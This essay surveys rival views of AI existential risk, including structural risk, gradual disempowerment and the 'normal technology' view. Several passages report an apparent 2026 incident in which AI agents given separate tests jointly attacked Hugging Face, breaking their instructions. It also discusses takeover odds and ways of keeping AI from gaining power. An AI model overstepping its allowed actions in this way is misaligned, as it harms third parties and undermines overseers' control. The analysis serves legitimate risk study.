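| A few | They may race, but can check one another and agree on limits more easily than many could | Attackers look for the developer with the weakest safeguards | Harder while the developers stay close and do not work together |
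| Many | Racing is hardest to stop, and one developer's misjudgement is enough | Hardest to prevent, especially with open weights, though defenders gain access too | Hardest if many developers are near the frontier, but distant followers offer little protection |

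## Rival views: many interacting systems and slow adoption

Several writers think the main danger comes from how companies, armies and governments react to AI, whoever builds it. They consider this danger existential, but if they are right, the number of frontier developers matters less. Others think AI will spread too slowly for any developer to decide humanity's future, and they worry much less about extinction.

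### How incentives lead to harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche. One skier may set it off, but on a steep enough slope somebody else would soon have done the same, so it is more useful to ask what made the slope so steep. They ask how a technology changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives affect how people build and use it.

Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 shows how incentives can make a technology more dangerous. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

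In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category, so an accident can have structural causes. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense, but one can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives were better.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds harmful feedback loops to the structural causes. Cyberattacks could create such a loop. If states expect AI to favour attackers, they have more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis. A rival that discovers a break-in then has a reason to invest in better AI for attacks.

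### AI and nuclear deterrence

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, AI makes it easier to find the missiles and submarines that a state needs to retaliate after a surprise attack. A simple calculation shows how this could affect a crisis. Let L be a state's loss if its rival strikes first and F its loss if it strikes first itself, with no loss if neither attacks. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability q, waiting costs it qL on average. Striking first then brings the smaller expected loss when

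q > F/L.

If L is 100 and the rival's submarines are safe, F might be 95, because a first strike would bring devastating retaliation. A government would then have to be 95% sure of an attack before striking made sense. If AI helped it destroy most of the rival's weapons, F might fall to 30, and being 30% sure would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side has more reason to suspect the other.

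No single decision-maker could remove this danger. The engineers might have built the tracking software for peaceful uses, and if they had refused, another company could have supplied it. A president who gave up the software could not easily prove it, because software is easy to copy and hide, and the president's submarines would still be exposed to the rival's system. The two governments could reduce the danger together, for instance by agreeing on waters where neither tracks the other's submarines. Rivals have made similar agreements before, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

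Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is not yet clear how plausible the scenario is. Finding every submarine at once is much harder than finding one. If AI had an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would locate all ten only 35% of the time, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders, nevertheless examines how AI could strengthen or threaten deterrence.

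The political scientist Nathan Sears used the term "survival interdependence" for a world in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. *We're all going to die?* reports his argument that treating existential threats as national security matters can make them worse. In the submarine example, each government makes its own country less safe by trying to protect it.

### Many systems without a leader

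In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that superhuman AI could arrive as a large collection of services. One service might translate, another design circuits, and others help develop new services. Each would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. Together they could match a superintelligent agent's abilities and speed up AI research, although none would have long-term goals of its own. An AI takeover would then be less likely, but people could still combine the services for terrible purposes.

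Customers may not want such a world, because they often prefer an agent that completes a long project to a set of tools they must coordinate themselves. Companies already sell such agents. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents given separate tests attacked a company together, shows that agents with limited tasks can still act outside them. Drexler's approach would need strict limits on what services can do and whom they can contact.

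In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how many interacting AI systems could endanger humanity. In one of his stories, companies automate their management because automated companies grow faster. They trade increasingly with one another, and people can no longer follow or regulate what they do. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. If one board slowed its company down, the others would take its business. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that the outcome stays much the same whichever companies or people are involved.

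Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) begins with reward misspecification across a whole society. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and discouraging reports might be easier than preventing crimes. If businesses and governments everywhere relied on such systems, official figures could keep getting better while people lost the ability to tell whether their lives were improving. Anyone who stopped using the systems would fall behind. In the second half of the essay, some systems learn to seek influence, and a shock such as a war makes many of them fail or turn on people at the same time.

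The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the second half of that process as a critical event hitting an already weakened society. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in the news, and repeated cyberattacks might exhaust hospitals and power companies. A country could survive both and then fail to cope with a pandemic it would once have contained. A regulator who looked at each problem separately might never identify the existential risk.

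### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because laws and elections make them do so. But they also need people to work, spend, spread ideas, pay taxes and fight. If AI could do all this, one of the main reasons to serve people would disappear:

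1. In the economy, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Wages become a smaller share of income, so what workers want to buy has less effect on what companies produce. Managers also hand over decisions, since slower human judgement puts a company at a disadvantage.
2. In culture, AI produces more of the news, art and conversation that shape people's beliefs. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them used to have trouble spreading, because they needed those people to pass them on. AI can keep such ideas in circulation if they attract attention or make money.
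3. In the state, governments tax AI companies instead of workers, and use AI in place of officials, police and soldiers. Citizens may keep the right to vote, but the government has less to fear if it ignores them.

People could lose influence without becoming much poorer. If wages make up 60% of an economy of size 100, workers have 60 to spend and everyone else has 40. If AI makes the economy ten times as large but wages fall to 5% of it, workers have 50 and everyone else has 950. Workers' incomes have fallen by only a sixth, but businesses have far less reason to consider what workers want.

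Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. Many political scientists think that governments funded by oil answer less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, has remained a democracy. This suggests that a country should secure its citizens' power before it stops needing their labour.

The three changes can reinforce one another. People with little income can't pay for political campaigns, and a government that depends on AI companies for revenue is unlikely to restrain them. If AI also shapes most public debate, fewer people may object. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence this way without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system. They consider the result a possible existential catastrophe.

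Humans may still own the AI companies, in which case the outcome might be extreme power concentration. But owners face the same pressure to delegate. If funds run by AI earn more than funds run by people, owners who insist on making their own decisions will gradually own less.

Political resistance could also interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted. But they would have to see the problem early, and rising economic output could hide it for years.

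### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

The main objection is that people with aligned AI would not let themselves lose influence. Their systems would warn them that it was happening, explain which policies would stop it and help them organise. If nobody received such a warning, the AI was not aligned, and the problem would again lie with its developers.

Defenders of the gradual picture answer that good advice to individuals may not change what they do together. A shop owner's aligned AI might correctly advise replacing the staff because a competitor is about to do the same. Every other owner would get similar advice, so the workers would lose their jobs even though each system served its user well. The most capable systems would also probably serve large companies and governments, whose interests often differ from those of ordinary citizens.

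This answer is less convincing if AI is good at negotiating as well as advising. The shop owners' systems could draft an agreement under which every shop kept some of its staff, and could check that the owners complied. But the agreement would still need a court to enforce it, and it would not bind foreign competitors. Aligned AI would therefore help most if people used it to act together while they still controlled the institutions that enforce agreements.

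### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the case for existential risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* contrasts their view with a "mirage" view, which treats AI as overhyped, and an "autonomous power" view. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform the world over decades, not a year or two. Mounk objects that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal.

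Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from its application in products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is often the slowest stage. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Factories benefited only after their owners rearranged buildings and work around electric production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

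Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistics to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance claims. Most relied on methods that were decades old. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn from its own mistakes within hours, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on the road kill people.

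Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use it, not with people working without it. They predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Success at raising money for charity would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

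The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the related argument that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in an ordinary sense, and that future models could surpass humans in the same sense. That seems right, but it does not answer the argument about power, because a very capable system gains power only if people give it access or it takes access for itself.

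Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations can use familiar methods to keep AI systems from gaining power, such as giving each system only the permissions it needs, auditing its work and building in automatic shutdowns. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI. People who take the superintelligence perspective mostly doubt that anyone could keep such capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on the systems' goals.

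### Resilience and restricted access

Slow adoption offers little protection from attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When asked to write a persuasive email, a model often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so resilience against phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords, means better email filters, browsers and training.

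Resilience could offset a more capable attacker. Suppose a would-be bioterrorist has a 10% chance of getting usable instructions and a 50% chance of then getting the materials, so the chance of both is 5%. If AI raises the first figure to 50% but better checks on orders reduce the second to 10%, the chance of both is still 5%.

The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the materials for nuclear weapons, and that competitors can reproduce its abilities within months. They expect governments that try to prevent this to need ever stricter controls, perhaps including limits on where researchers may work. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them with few other defences.

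But resilience depends on many more people than nonproliferation does. Legislatures must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies must improve their security. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at this. Their *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) gives the example of pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them.

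Slow adoption also creates a serious problem for the normal-technology view. If hospitals take years to adopt useful AI, they may take just as long to adopt defences against it, while attackers can use a new model on the day it appears. Delaying public access by several months would then be valuable, even though access could not be restricted for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help briefly, but they consider it more urgent to build defences before the capabilities spread.

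They also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is secret and it needs separate study, so their argument doesn't cover the nuclear example above. For civilian AI, they expect ordinary regulation to deal with most races between companies. After its fatal crash, Uber sold its self-driving unit, while Waymo, which is known for caution, became the leader. They contrast this with social media, where it is much harder to prove which company caused a harm and regulators have been slow to act.

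### How both sides read the events of 2026

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the AI Futures Project before the events of 2026, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow and that there are strict limits on the speed of AI progress. The AI Futures Project says the biggest disagreement is about self-improvement. It expects AI to enter a self-improving loop within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to invalidate predictions based on earlier technologies.

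Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. METR's finding that AI had accelerated research at Anthropic fits the critics' expectations, although Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected AI to play a gradually larger role in its own development. The wider economy looked much more normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI were growing. He still thought AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, because even its developers do not know which dangerous abilities will emerge.

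The attack on Hugging Face counts against two claims in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise primarily from deploying AI rather than developing it, but most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. They had also argued that an organisation would immediately shut down and redesign a system that broke rules to reach its goal. But OpenAI kept testing after its staff noticed warning signs, and the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor expected came only after the attack.

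In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao describes a dispute over whether the attack was the beginning of a machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure. Narayanan and Kapoor take a more moderate position in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* They call warnings of existential risk sincere but wrong, and treat AI as an amplifier of existing weaknesses. They find Amodei's warning that a group of agents could take over the internet somewhat exaggerated, but not obviously impossible. Five years earlier, Narayanan had told his students, without mentioning AI, that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time.

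They also complain that journalists paid far less attention to the summer's attacks than to Jacob Coxon's resignation and his prediction of extinction. They think fear of extinction draws attention away from risks with better evidence behind them. On this view, the attacks are a reason to improve computer security whatever one believes about superintelligence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI resembles earlier inventions. But its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for the opposite reason to theirs, because if AI is abnormally powerful, defenders cannot risk slowing down.

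### Doubts about doom estimates

In the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, two longtime critics of apocalyptic environmental claims examined similar claims about AI. Like other sceptics, they attribute the Hugging Face attack to how OpenAI trained, tested and isolated its agents, and see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push an aircraft to its limits to learn how it fails. The comparison is helpful, but limited, because a test flight should not damage another company's property.

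They call the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply the word both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks its instructions. Some writers do use the word that loosely, but on the usual definitions the first case is misuse and the second is misalignment. People disagree about what a superintelligence ought to value, but OpenAI's instructions to its agents did not allow them to attack Hugging Face.

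The Breakthrough writers' argument about extinction is more persuasive. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. It found extinction through extremely potent greenhouse gases plausible, since AI might produce them secretly on a huge scale. The Breakthrough writers ask why AI could secretly take over enough industry to make the gases but not to make more warheads. The difficulty of enriching uranium may be part of the answer. They are surely right, though, that a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be reason enough to act.

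In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to numerical estimates of the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no close precedent and no reliable model, so any figure is a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict people's freedom on the basis of such judgements. Yet a government that decides not to act also relies on a judgement that the risk is low enough. Cheap measures such as incident reporting depend much less on these judgements than a ban on publishing powerful models does.

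*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of different sizes, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can check the forecasts for smaller disasters against what happens. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for the death of all humans within a decade. These estimates conflict, because any disaster that killed everyone would also kill a billion people. A good record on small disasters would be some evidence for the lower figures, but not much if the largest disasters have different causes.

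### Which claims each view rejects

Most of these views reject only part of the argument for the superintelligence perspective:

| View | What it rejects | Effect on existential risk | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Accident and misuse cover most of the danger | Moves much of it to relations between rivals | Regulators, and rival governments together |
| AI services | The future would depend on one agent's goals | Lowers the risk of takeover but not of misuse | Designers, and organisations that combine services |
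| Multipolar failure | Disaster requires a decisive lead, and developers make the choices that matter most | Moves it to competition between automated organisations | Legislatures and competitors together |
| Accumulative risk | Disaster requires one dominant agent | Moves it to harms that build up over time | Agencies that protect networks, public health and trust |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disaster requires a decisive lead, an accident or misuse | Moves it to the economy, culture and the state | Voters and legislatures, while they still have influence |
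| Normal technology | Superintelligence as usually described, a decisive lead and the special importance of developers | Lowers it considerably, but leaves serious harms such as inequality | Regulators in each industry, employers and public services |

Only the normal-technology view directly disputes that AI agents could far exceed humans. People who hold the other views can agree that such agents are coming and still expect a disaster that involves no single ruler. The Breakthrough writers also want people to worry less about the goals AI might have and more about how humans might use it. On every view, developers have some responsibility because they decide how easily others can supervise or misuse their systems, but they could not remove the danger alone.

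### Whether both pictures can be true

AI could spread slowly through the economy while it improves quickly inside a few companies, since a software intelligence explosion would not require hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against a company gaining a technical lead, but stronger evidence against that lead becoming decisive.

A gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden takeover more likely to succeed, so people who study one or the other may be describing two stages of the same disaster. If people have a 90% chance of noticing a takeover attempt and a 90% chance of stopping it once they notice, the attempt succeeds 19% of the time. If years of dependence on AI reduce both chances to 60%, it succeeds 64% of the time.

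The normal-technology view could also be right at first and wrong later. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they do not know what comes after it. But they are wrong about the coming decade if, as the AI Futures Project expects, self-improvement soon produces systems that people cannot keep from gaining power. The two sides expect different things from very capable systems inside AI companies, so what outsiders can learn about those systems will probably help more than employment figures in judging between the two views.

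Some policies make sense on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known risks. They acknowledge that publishing powerful models might help society adapt if AI is a normal technology, but make a superintelligence harder to control. They would publish cautiously and be ready to change course, though nobody could recall the models already published.
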